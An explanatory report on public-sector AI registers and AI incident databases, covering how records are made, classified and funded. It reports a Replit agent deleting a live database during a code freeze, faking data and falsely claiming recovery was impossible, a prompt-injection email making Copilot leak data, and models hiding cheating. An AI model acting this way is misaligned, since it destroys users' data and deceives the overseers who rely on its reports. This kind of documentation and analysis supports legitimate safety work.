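Another 110 entries carry a new label for uses that agencies presumed were high-impact but then decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the principal-basis test is extremely narrow. Friedler argued that the test is also hard to apply, because AI usually informs a person who makes the final decision. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Her question seems right for the clinical summaries, because a doctor always makes the decision but may never see what the summary left out.

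NASA replied that it had initially identified three uses as possibly high-impact but ruled them out after a thorough assessment, and that strict safety standards keep most of its AI in research. The 110 entries at least make such judgements visible, which is also the purpose of the EU's register of exempt systems.

### How complete the US entries are

Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risks. The figure counts an entry with one blank the same as an entry with nine, so it doesn't show how much information is missing overall. Several agencies revised their inventories around a compliance deadline in early April 2026, shortly before the study came out. FedScoop reported that some added detail, while others removed the high-impact label. Either change would reduce the number of incomplete high-impact entries, but only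 the first would give the public more information.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can see entries that are withheld from the public. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. In June 2025, the agency's internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The public list therefore included fewer than half of the agency's active AI uses. Some of the secrecy may be justified, because knowing how the agency selects returns for audit could help people evade taxes, but those systems may also be the ones that matter most to honest taxpayers.

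Some agencies published no inventory for years. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, GAO found that the Small Business Administration issued none from 2021 to 2024. The agency published its first in March 2026, although federal law had required inventories for much of that period. It listed seven uses of AI, all at an early stage.

### The British and Dutch registers

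The UK government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. Each record has a short description for general readers and a longer section on who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into a decision, what data it uses, and what risks it poses. Departments can withhold information on grounds such as national security, or if publishing it would help people cheat the system.

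A British record can therefore explain people's role in a decision better than most American entries, which have no field for it. But the government had difficulty getting departments to write these records. In January 2025, almost a year after the government announced the requirement, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records.

The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in some cases with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Ministries and municipalities use the register to list simpler algorithms as well as AI. Entries describe an algorithm's purpose, legal basis and data, and the role of human staff. No general law required registration when the register opened, and public bodies can leave out sensitive material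 on subjects such as criminal investigation.

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out. They named 433, of which about 5% were in the public register. Many were experiments, which the organisations had less reason to register, so the share missing was probably smaller among systems in regular use. The audit is still a better test of completeness than counting blank fields, because the auditors started with the systems and then looked for them in the register.

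### Who uses the registers

Journalists and researchers who use these registers are much easier to find than members of the public who do. Brookings notes that most analysis and reporting on federal AI relies on OMB's combined list of agency inventories. Members of the public may have little reason to look, since they would first have to suspect that an agency had used AI in their case.

The registers show some of the AI products that agencies use. Government Executive found 102 federal uses of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 of Anthropic's Claude, with most of the Claude uses at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. This information became useful when the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, because anyone could look up which agencies had reported using it. The true numbers are probably higher, because agencies are meant to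 enter the vendor's name in the field on OMB's form that covers how the system was developed, and Brookings found that most of the 2025 entries give no details of that development.

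## How does an event become a record in an incident database?

Registers describe systems in normal use, whereas an incident database starts from something that went wrong. In July 2025, for example, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from a live database. This happened during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to the live system. Lemkin described the events on social media, and news outlets picked up the story.

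The deletion became Incident 1152 in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The OECD's automated monitor (AIM) and a new registry for AI agents also recorded it, so the three methods can be compared on the same facts.

### From news article to incident number

AIID's submission form has fields for one source's web address, title, author, publication date and full text, and for the number of the incident the source describes. The submitter leaves the number blank if the event seems new.

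AIID keeps each source separate from its own account of the event. Atherton and McGregor, who edit the database, call the source a "report" and the account an "incident ID". For example, Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) is Report 5577, which AIID links to Incident 1152. Editors remove advertisements and menus from an article but keep its wording, because they treat it as evidence. They write the incident's title and description themselves, so the report's headline still has "goes rogue", while the incident's title has the drier "reportedly executed unauthorized destructive commands".

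Before creating a new incident, an editor asks five questions:

- Does the source describe a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help cause the event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The Replit case easily passes the first four. AIID normally excludes errors confined to testing, and Lemkin was only running an experiment, but the agent had access to a live database. If it had deleted a practice copy, an editor would probably have rejected the report.

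The editor also has to check whether AIID already has the event, by searching for the people, companies and systems involved and for distinctive phrases. AIID now lists five articles under incident 1152. At least three of them attribute the story to Lemkin, so they are not five independent confirmations. However, two headlines mention an apology from Replit's chief executive, so there is little reason to doubt that the deletion happened.

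Later news about the same event goes into the existing record. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, and a regulator's notice of investigation, a lawsuit or a recall would each be another report on the same incident. Without this rule, a failure that led to years of litigation would look like many failures.

### The core fields

The table shows the main fields and what the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* page has in each.

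| Field | What editors enter | Incident 1152 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The system and the harm, in cautious words | Replit's agent reportedly ran destructive commands during a freeze, with loss of live data |
| Date | When the event happened, if known | July 18, 2025 |
| Description | One neutral paragraph of about 500 characters | The deletion; fake data and test results; a false claim that nobody could restore the data, which delayed recovery |
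| Alleged developer | Whoever built or supplied the AI | Replit, along with several names of products and types of system |
| Alleged deployer | Whoever chose, operated or deliberately used it | The same list |
| Alleged harmed parties | People, organisations or interests that suffered | SaaStr, Lemkin, users of the SaaStr database, and developers who use Replit for live systems |
| Implicated systems | Named products and general classes | Replit AI agent; "AI agent systems" and three other classes |
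| Editor's note | Optional clarification | A link to a similar incident |

Editors combine specific names with general classes. They use the name "Replit AI agent" to make the record precise, and the class "AI agent systems" so that a researcher can find it alongside failures of other companies' agents.

Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that nearly all AIID records have their core fields filled in, but the optional labels for types of harm and causes of failure are much less complete. As of March 2026, the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four per incident.

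A completed field can still be wrong or debatable. Lemkin or SaaStr was arguably a deployer under AIID's own definition, since Lemkin chose the tool and used it. But the record names SaaStr only as a harmed party, so a search for companies that deployed AI agents would miss it. The distinction between developer and deployer is clear when a hospital installs a vendor's software, but less clear when a customer uses an agent on the vendor's own platform.

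The record also lists products and types of system as developers and deployers of the agent. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to list these only under implicated systems, and they give a high priority to correcting old records that list them elsewhere. Until editors correct those records, counts of incidents by developer will include some "developers" that are not organisations.

### How records change

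Editors can revise a record long after they publish it. They may add reports, correct a date, note an investigation, or merge two names that refer to the same company. Merging needs particular care because the software suggests pairs of similar names that may belong to a company and its product, and editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface.

The rules also change. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, because editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. In June 2026 McGregor wrote that the team was still refining the criteria after eight years. The second version of the editors' guide, from October 2026, introduced "AI coding assistants" as a standard label, but Incident 1152 still has the older "LLM-integrated code assistant". Editors don't have to research the systems in an old record again whenever they edit it. This is sensible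 for a small team, but a search for the new label will miss some older cases.

### Issues, variants and responses

AIID has separate terms for things that are related to an incident but are not new incidents in the ordinary sense.

If a researcher had shown that Replit's agent could ignore a freeze, but nobody had lost any data, AIID would have classed the finding as an issue, because the danger had not yet led to an event.

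A variant is a separate event involving the same AI system, with similar causes and harm. If the agent had deleted another customer's database in the same way, that would have been a variant of Incident 1152. Readers can submit variants on the incident's page, even if the events haven't been reported elsewhere. In principle, AIID could therefore learn of failures that journalists never reported, although the Replit page lists no variants.

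In the similar incident that the editor's note mentions, Google's coding tool Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files after misreading a series of commands. AIID links the two as related incidents, a category editors use when events have something important in common but may have different causes. The Gemini incident is not a variant, because it involved a different system.

An incident response is a concrete action someone takes because of the event, such as investigating it, fixing the product, compensating a victim or bringing a lawsuit. Incident 1152 has the label "Responded", and one of its five articles counts as a report on the response. The label shows only that someone acted, and it would be the same for a thorough redesign and a minor fix. A reader has to open the article to find out what Replit did.

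### Hard cases

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents, described those that were difficult to handle with their method, and found four recurring problems.

Some incidents are hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is uncertain when the discriminatory part of the algorithm came into use. The harm has no obvious end either, because families fell into severe financial difficulty and many children went into foster care. It is also debatable whether this was one incident or one for every family. Atherton and McGregor's guide gives editors an order of preference for dates: the event itself, the first documented harm, a lawsuit or investigation, the first public report and, as a last resort, the source's publication date. A record's date can therefore be years later than the harm,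 and readers may have to check the editor's note to find out.

Several AIID records concern crashes of the same car models, and the news reports often lack the technical detail that would show whether the causes were the same. One record covers a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Chatbots can produce even more similar incidents, because an error that affects a tiny share of conversations can still reach thousands of people. AIID groups similar incidents as variants, but a database required to record every case would need a quick way to do this. Paeth and colleagues also see a role for specialised collections, such as an existing database of political deepfakes.

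Editors face a similar choice with disinformation campaigns, which may include hundreds of posts over several years. The current guide allows one record for the whole campaign and another for a single episode, if both would be useful to people searching the database. This helps researchers find cases, but it also means the number of incidents partly depends on what editors considered useful.

Some harms are spread over many people. One record alleges that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the 2020 US result. It is hard to identify anyone harmed by a particular recommendation, even if the overall effect on politics was bad. Paeth and colleagues explain that AIID chose to include such cases. The 2026 guide seems stricter, because it treats a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue. An editor who received the YouTube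 case today might well classify it differently.

AIID's editors rely mostly on public sources, which seldom reveal how a system worked or how many people it affected. Paeth and colleagues point out that companies don't always know either. A customer may have changed the system's settings, or nobody may have kept the logs. Even compulsory reporting would therefore leave gaps. Editors also have to judge what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe.

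AIID expresses doubt mainly through word choice. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for disputed claims, and state a fact directly once a court or regulator has established it. If a company settles a lawsuit without admitting fault, the wrongdoing remains "alleged". One of the optional labelling schemes separates known causes from possible ones, but the core fields have no equivalent, so "reportedly" covers a wide range of certainty. It appears three times in the description of Incident 1152, including once for the deletion itself. The current guide lets editors state an event directly if the company has admitted it, so they could probably drop "reportedly" for the deletion if Replit's apology amounts to an admission.

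### The same event in AIM and AIAAIC

AI, rather than an editor, wrote the record of the Replit case in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). The monitor groups news articles about the same event, and AI then writes a summary, assigns labels and gives a reason for calling the event an incident or a hazard. The site is still a trial version, and the OECD warns that its contents don't represent the official views of the organisation or its members.

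The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) classifies the event as an incident with economic and reputational harm to a business, citing "permanent data loss". But in AIID's description, the agent's false claim about restoring the data delayed recovery, which implies that data was recovered. The AIM entry dates from July 19, a day after AIID's date for the event, so it may reflect early coverage. A reader who saw only AIM would probably think the damage was worse than it was.

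AIM's labels are also less helpful in this case. They describe the agent's tasks as generating content and acting as a chatbot, but omit its ability to run commands on a live system. They don't identify the developer or deployer, although the summary names Replit.

Automation lets AIM cover far more than a few editors could write up, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards listed in early December 2026. AIM also publishes the reason for each classification, which is good practice because readers can see how the software reached a doubtful result. But AIM accepts material that AIID's editors would normally reject. One of its hazards from December 2, 2026 is Elon Musk's warning that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. AIID's guide excludes forecasts unless they come with an actual event.

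Curators compile the AIAAIC Repository by hand and include controversies as well as incidents. The Replit deletion would probably qualify as an incident there, because it was a sudden, public event that caused a loss. Curators would then describe the system, the sector, the risks and harms, and how the organisation governed the system. If the agent had not deleted anything, but customers had publicly objected to how much access it had, AIAAIC could still have recorded a controversy, whereas AIID would have treated it as an issue at most.

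### A registry for AI agents

None of these databases requires an editor to record how an agent failed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) aims to fill this gap with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Each record must have fields for the agent's part in the event, how independently it acted, what it could do, what triggered the event, and whether any safeguard worked. It must also include a word-for-word quotation from a source. If the sources don't support an answer, the field is marked as missing.

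In this registry the Replit event is AIR-2025-0061. The curators rated the agent "semi-autonomous" because it issued several serious commands without asking Lemkin to approve each one, but as part of a task he had given it. They base this rating on what the agent did in the event and ignore how the company advertises it.

Even when a field is compulsory, the information for it may be unavailable. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources had no information on whether safeguards worked, and the agent's level of access to tools is recorded as unknown in all 487. The requirement still lets researchers see how much is missing. In AIID, by contrast, a reader often can't tell whether an editor looked for a missing detail.

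The registry also separates actual harm from harm that researchers showed to be possible. In June 2025, for example, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues recorded this as a demonstration because they found no evidence that it had harmed a customer. AIID would normally call it an issue. Disclosures and demonstrations by researchers make up 285 of the registry's 487 records. Only five of those involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the other 202, so the total number of records is a poor measure of how often agents cause harm.

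The registry is more useful to people who design safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Every case involves an attacker who plants instructions for the agent to find. But the registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them caused harm. The Replit deletion appears to be one of these, so a company that used only InjecAgent would not be testing for a repeat of it.

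One curator assigned the labels and a second person checked every record, but the checker could see the curator's answers, so nobody has measured whether two people would agree independently. The registry also drew on existing incident databases, so an event that appears in both AIID and the registry hasn't necessarily been confirmed twice. Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, which sells security products for AI agents. They disclose this conflict of interest and plan a correction process independent of the company, but the process wasn't running when they completed the dataset.

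| Database | Who writes the record | The Replit event |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | A human editor, from linked reports | Incident 1152; names an alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties |
| AIM | Software, from grouped news articles | An incident; gives harm types and a reason, but no developer or deployer label |
| AIAAIC | Human curators, from public sources | Probably an incident; would describe the system, sector, harm and governance |
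| Agent Incident Registry | A human curator and a second reviewer | AIR-2025-0061; gives the agent's degree of independence and marks unknowns |

### Could software match reports to incidents?

AIID might be able to automate part of its work without automating as much as AIM does. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested software that suggests which existing incident a new report belongs to. They used a copy of AIID from October 2024 with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. Their program turns the text of each report and incident into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks the incidents by how closely their lists match the new report's.

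In a test on 475 reports, the right incident was among the program's top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a standard method that compares words. Accuracy fell to 77.2% when the program used only titles, without the body of the article. In another test, Russo and colleagues trained the program on growing batches of reports in date order. Accuracy for the top three rose from 92.1% with the smallest batch to 95.3% with the largest, although it dipped to 88.3% in between.

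These are good results for a tool that gives an editor a short list to check. But every report in the test belonged to an incident that was already in the database. The program always produces a ranking, and the study didn't test whether it could recognise when an event was new to AIID, which is often the harder decision. The descriptions may also have made the task easier, since AIID's editors wrote them after reading reports on the same incidents. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the program in AIID's workflow.

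Matching by text alone can also pair unrelated incidents. A simpler feature on AIID's website already suggests incidents with similar wording. For the Replit deletion, its suggestions include a security robot that fell into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube's AI banned by mistake. A human editor chose the Gemini CLI case, a much closer match.

### Who does the work, and who pays

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends heavily on one person. Its *About* page lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, and credits Atherton with submitting 902 new incidents. Anonymous contributors submitted 156, and the next named person submitted 93. Relying on one person probably makes the records more consistent, but it also means the collection reflects what Atherton has time to find and read.

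The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, has three voting board members. Much of its technical help comes from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. The AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024) announced that partnership, and four of the institute's engineers now work on the site.

The OECD, which is funded by its member governments, runs AIM. AIM gets its articles from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, and processes them on Microsoft's Azure cloud. AIAAIC remains an independent initiative.

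AIID's costs have been rising. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) reported more than 400,000 active users in 2025. That November, the site sent out as much data as nearly 80,000 copies of the whole database, and in December the traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free. He suspects that some visitors were AI agents. The money AIID raises also has to pay for new records, labels, software maintenance and research.

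McGregor doubts that charitable foundations are a good way to fund routine upkeep, so he turned to companies that help other businesses manage AI risks and comply with rules. In January 2026 the Collaborative began a one-year trial with a limited number of sponsors, led by Trustible, which sells AI risk management and compliance software. These companies have a reason to want the database to survive. Trustible's own lists of risks already draw heavily on AIID's data, and Trustible (2026) announced that its customers would get alerts about new incidents involving the models, vendors and uses of AI that they track.

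The arrangement could also give sponsors influence. The offer on the AI Incident Database blog includes early and guaranteed access to data, joint branding, and "direct input into the development of the database". Sponsors might use that input only to request features such as a better search page, but they could also influence which incidents get priority or how editors label them. Sponsors of this kind may benefit if AI looks risky, because that helps them sell their services. They may also have customers who don't want to be listed in the database as deployers.

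Andrew Gamino-Cheong, co-founder and chief technology officer of the sponsor, Trustible, said that AIID had kept editorial control in-house and should continue to, and that his company wanted to support its independence without shaping it. That commitment is welcome, but a published rule from the Collaborative would be a stronger safeguard, because it would bind every sponsor and still apply if Trustible changed its position. McGregor's funding post contains no such rule and no explanation of who would edit a record in which a sponsor or one of its customers was the alleged deployer.

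## How are incidents classified, and do classifiers agree?

The core fields of an incident record cover the date, the companies and the people harmed. To count incidents of one kind, or learn what usually goes wrong, researchers also need labels from a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies that classify the harm an incident caused from those that classify why it happened.

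In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* page holds 25 reports on the crash. The harm is obvious, but the cause is harder to classify. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) explain in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* that the car's AI had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians, so it recognised Herzberg late. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB also named Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

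### Classifying the harm

Hoffmann and Frase developed their framework at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the framework, an event counts as AI harm only if it has four elements:

- an entity, which can be a person, an organisation, a place or a thing
- a harm event, in which the entity definitely suffered harm, or a harm issue, in which it did not but reasonably could have
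- a direct link between the harm and the AI's behaviour
- an AI system

CSET decides whether a harm is directly linked to an AI much as AIID's editors do, by asking whether the harm would have happened without the AI. It counts the Uber crash as directly linked, but not the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check.

The framework also separates tangible from intangible harm. A third party can observe and verify tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income. Outsiders usually can't observe intangible harm directly, and they often disagree about whether it occurred. In one case, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

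The version CSET applied to AIID covers three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, unequal treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It has no separate category for psychological harm or loss of privacy.

CSET's definition of AI harm greatly reduces some counts. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, annotators labelled 15 incidents in education, but only six met the definition, compared with 21 of 28 in transport and storage. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 but has since stopped, so most of the database has no CSET labels.

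### Classifying the technical cause

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposed the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy. Annotators use it to record what the system was for, what technology it used and which technical failures led to the harm.

The worked example is an Arabic Facebook post that read "good morning". Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "hurt them", and the mistake led to an arrest, according to the AI Incident Database's *Palestinian Facebook users* page. An annotator can take the system's goal, translation, from the news reports. The annotator then looks up earlier translation incidents to see what technologies those systems used, and combines this with expert knowledge to choose the likely technology. The same process is repeated for the likely failures. Each label comes with a supporting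 passage from a report. The annotator marks a label "known" if it is almost certainly right and "potential" if it is probably right.

This method produces useful labels from news reports that give little detail, but it can spread mistakes, since a wrong guess about one translation system may influence the labels for the next. The annotators were researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise, yet they marked 51% of the labels in the first 41 incidents as only "potential". They assigned an average of nearly four technical causes to each incident.

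Most of the uncertainty is about how a system works. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, annotators marked a goal as "potential" in only three incidents, but they marked the convolutional neural network, a common technology for recognising images, as "potential" in 39 and "known" in 47.

GMF is also of little use for incidents in which the technology worked as intended. Paeth and colleagues give the example of deepfakes, where the harm comes from how someone chose to use the software. They counted 188 incidents with GMF labels.

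### The MIT taxonomies

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects AI risks from many publications and classifies them by cause and by domain. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and discrimination, and more than 20 subdomains.

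The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows labels that software assigned to 988 incidents. Some combinations of labels are hard to interpret. The main cause is labeled "AI" for 699 incidents and "human" or "other" for the other 289, but 416 incidents are labeled "intentional", so at least 127 must be both "AI" and "intentional". The definitions allow this, for instance when someone programs an AI to deceive people, but a reader could easily think the AI itself had bad intentions.

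The table applies each taxonomy's definitions to the Uber crash. Annotators who had only the news reports might choose differently.

| Taxonomy | Labels that fit the crash | What they show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible harm event; death; transport; test by the developer in real conditions | Someone died, and the AI's behaviour was part of the reason | Why the AI and the operator both failed |
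| GMF | Goal: autonomous driving; technology: visual object detection; failure: poor generalisation, meaning errors in unfamiliar situations | A technical weakness that engineers could look for in other cars | The operator's phone and Uber's risk assessment |
| MIT causal | AI or human; unintentional; before deployment | Nobody meant to cause the crash | How the software's error and the operator's combined |
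| MIT domain | Lack of capability or robustness; possibly overreliance and unsafe use | The general kind of risk | How severe the harm was |

Several of these labels are debatable. CSET's annotators also record how autonomously a system was operating during the incident. The car's design fits the middle level, at which a human watches the system and can override it. But the operator was looking at her phone, so for most of the trip nobody was properly watching.

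Someone using the MIT causal taxonomy would probably choose "AI" as the main cause after reading about the software, but "human" after reading the NTSB's findings. MIT also treats a system as deployed only when end users, not just its developers, are using it. By that rule the crash happened before deployment, even though the car was on a public road and killed a member of the public.

### The OECD's 29 criteria

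Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out a standard form that governments could use for voluntary or compulsory reports. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including AIID and an OECD website on product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that covered important gaps. Only seven of the 29 are compulsory.

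| Group | Criteria | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title; description; how the AI is related to the incident; submitter; date; country; supporting material; product name and version; developer or deployer | Title, description, relation to the AI, submitter, supporting material |
| Harm details (4) | Severity; type; quantity; whether anyone used the system wrongly | Severity, type |
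| People and planet (3) | Who was affected; effects on human rights; relevant OECD principles | None |
| Economic context (4) | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment | None |
| Data and input (1) | Any link to the training data | None |
| AI model (3) | Any link to the model; usage rights; interaction between AI systems | None |
| Task and output (2) | The system's task; its level of autonomy | None |
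| Other (3) | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; further information | None |

Naming the product and the companies behind it is optional. This makes sense for a form anyone can fill in, since a person turned down for a loan may not know whose software the bank used. But a report without those details is of little use to someone deciding whether to buy a particular product.

The compulsory question about causes has six main answers, and submitters can choose more than one. In three of them, the AI caused the incident directly, contributed to it, or failed to act when it should have. The other three are human error, failure to comply with the law, and a combined category for overreliance and intentional misuse. For the Uber crash, a submitter could select both "contributing factor" and "human error", which describes the event better than a single choice between AI and human would.

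The combined category is less successful. Perset and colleagues illustrate it with a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggestion and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. Better training might help the doctor, but it would not stop the surveillance. Unless submitters add an explanation, an analyst can't tell these cases apart.

### A language model as the classifier

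People have labelled only a few hundred AIID incidents under CSET or GMF. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to cover far more. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* page, the company Arcola AI built and runs the software. The software rates each incident for 13 types of harm on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten types are based on CSET's work, and the tracker's developers added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

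The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes how the software works in two steps. First, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model summarises the incident, lists the reported harms and assigns the MIT labels. The model then rates the severity of each harm using only structured information about the harms, because the commentary in news articles had contributed to wrong ratings. This is a sensible precaution against sensational reporting, but it means the model cannot detect in the second step any harm it missed in the first.

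"Negligible" covers both trivial harm and no reported harm of that type. A "negligible" rating for psychological harm may therefore mean only that no journalist asked the victim about it. The scale also leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

The tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so ratings could change when Anthropic updates the model, even if the definitions stay the same. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 35% of incidents in the EU AI Act's high-risk category and 3% in its prohibited category. In the repository's current *Incident Overview*, the shares are 26% and 5%. New incidents may explain the difference, or the tool may have classified old ones differently.

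### How often do classifiers agree?

There is little published evidence on whether classifiers agree. CSET had two people label each incident independently before a peer review. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm, and agreed most consistently about deaths. Paeth and colleagues give no agreement rate, but they report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement without eliminating it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience to the task.

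The MIT tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* page claims that the model's classifications agree with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It gives no figure or sample size, and it describes the supporting article as forthcoming. The page advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative and to check them with further analysis.

Even if the claim is correct, a model that agrees with the consensus only as often as two experts agree with each other may be less accurate than either expert. A consensus removes some individual mistakes, so an expert will usually agree with it more often than with another expert.

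A simple percentage would not settle the question either. In the MIT labels on AIID, 958 of 988 incidents are "post-deployment", so a program that gave every incident that label would be right 97% of the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two annotators who chose timing labels at random, in the same proportions as on AIID, would agree about 94% of the time, so an actual agreement rate of 97% gives a kappa of only about 0.5. Labels for the main cause are more evenly spread, so chance agreement is about 58%, and an actual rate of 80% gives roughly the same kappa.

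The severity ratings need this correction even more, because most incidents probably cause only a few of the 13 types of harm, so most ratings should be "negligible". A model could therefore match the experts on the great majority of ratings and still often misjudge the serious cases. The forthcoming article would be most useful if it reported results for each type of harm and counted the "negligible" ratings separately.

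### Finding out why an agent failed

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a more detailed way to investigate causes. They borrow from aviation and other fields in which investigators trace an accident back through a chain of human and organisational failures. Their framework has three types of cause:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, its learning methods, its standing instructions, and the surrounding code that connects the model to its tools.
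- Contextual factors come from the particular task and setting, such as an unclear request, a web page containing hidden instructions, or more access than the agent needs.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, make a sound decision or carry it out. They are closest to the incident itself and usually arise from the other two types.

Three problems could have contributed when Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. The surrounding code might have failed to pass on the instruction to freeze all changes, or the agent might have received it and misunderstood what the freeze covered. The agent also evidently had enough access to delete live data. Each explanation calls for a different fix, but the news reports mostly describe what the agent did and what it told Lemkin afterwards.

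To choose between such explanations, investigators need logs of the agent's inputs and actions, documentation of the system, and information about the agent's tools. They may also need its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Journalists seldom see any of this. Users may have only part of it, and companies have little reason to publish material that could reveal private data or trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and deployers keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

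Full access to a company's records would not always reveal the cause of an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had all the relevant records, but could only suggest that several changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem. A model's chain of thought can also mislead investigators. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about how to cheat led them to hide bad behaviour.

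Some causes also fit more than one type. A badly chosen training reward is part of the system, but it also defines the agent's task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy. That is good advice for investigating one failure, but it would make different analysts' totals hard to compare.

### One taxonomy or several?

The main argument for a single taxonomy is that researchers can't combine figures from databases that classify incidents differently. Hoffmann and Frase warn that studies of different databases may lead to different recommendations, and that readers may be unable to tell why. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a common form now, because it would be expensive to align their reporting systems later.

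Sidhu and colleagues accept that conflicting legal definitions cause trouble, since a definition determines who has to report. But they think several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. The Uber crash supports this view, since an engineer needs to know that the software had trouble with jaywalkers, while a manager of test drivers needs to know about the driver's phone use.

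A single taxonomy would also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a set of technology labels that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Hoffmann and Frase suggest a compromise in which organisations start from a shared framework, adapt it to their needs and document every change. That seems best for judgements about harm and cause, on which reasonable people will continue to differ. The case for one standard is much stronger for basic facts such as the date, the country, the product's name and version, and the companies involved. If every database recorded these the same way, researchers could match records of the same event and then apply whichever taxonomy suited their question. The OECD framework leaves all of these facts optional, but Perset and colleagues let adopters make more of its criteria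 compulsory.

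## Do rising incident counts mean rising harm?

Both large incident databases are growing quickly. According to *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, the AI Incident Database (AIID) had 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. In the OECD's automated monitor (AIM), monthly incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, and the six-month average was 326.

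Total harm has probably risen too, since far more people use AI than in 2022. But the counts can't show by how much, or whether each use of AI has become more or less dangerous.

### Why the totals differ

AIM adds almost as many incidents in a month as AIID does in a year. This is partly because AIM automatically searches news in many languages, while AIID's editors see mostly English-language reports.

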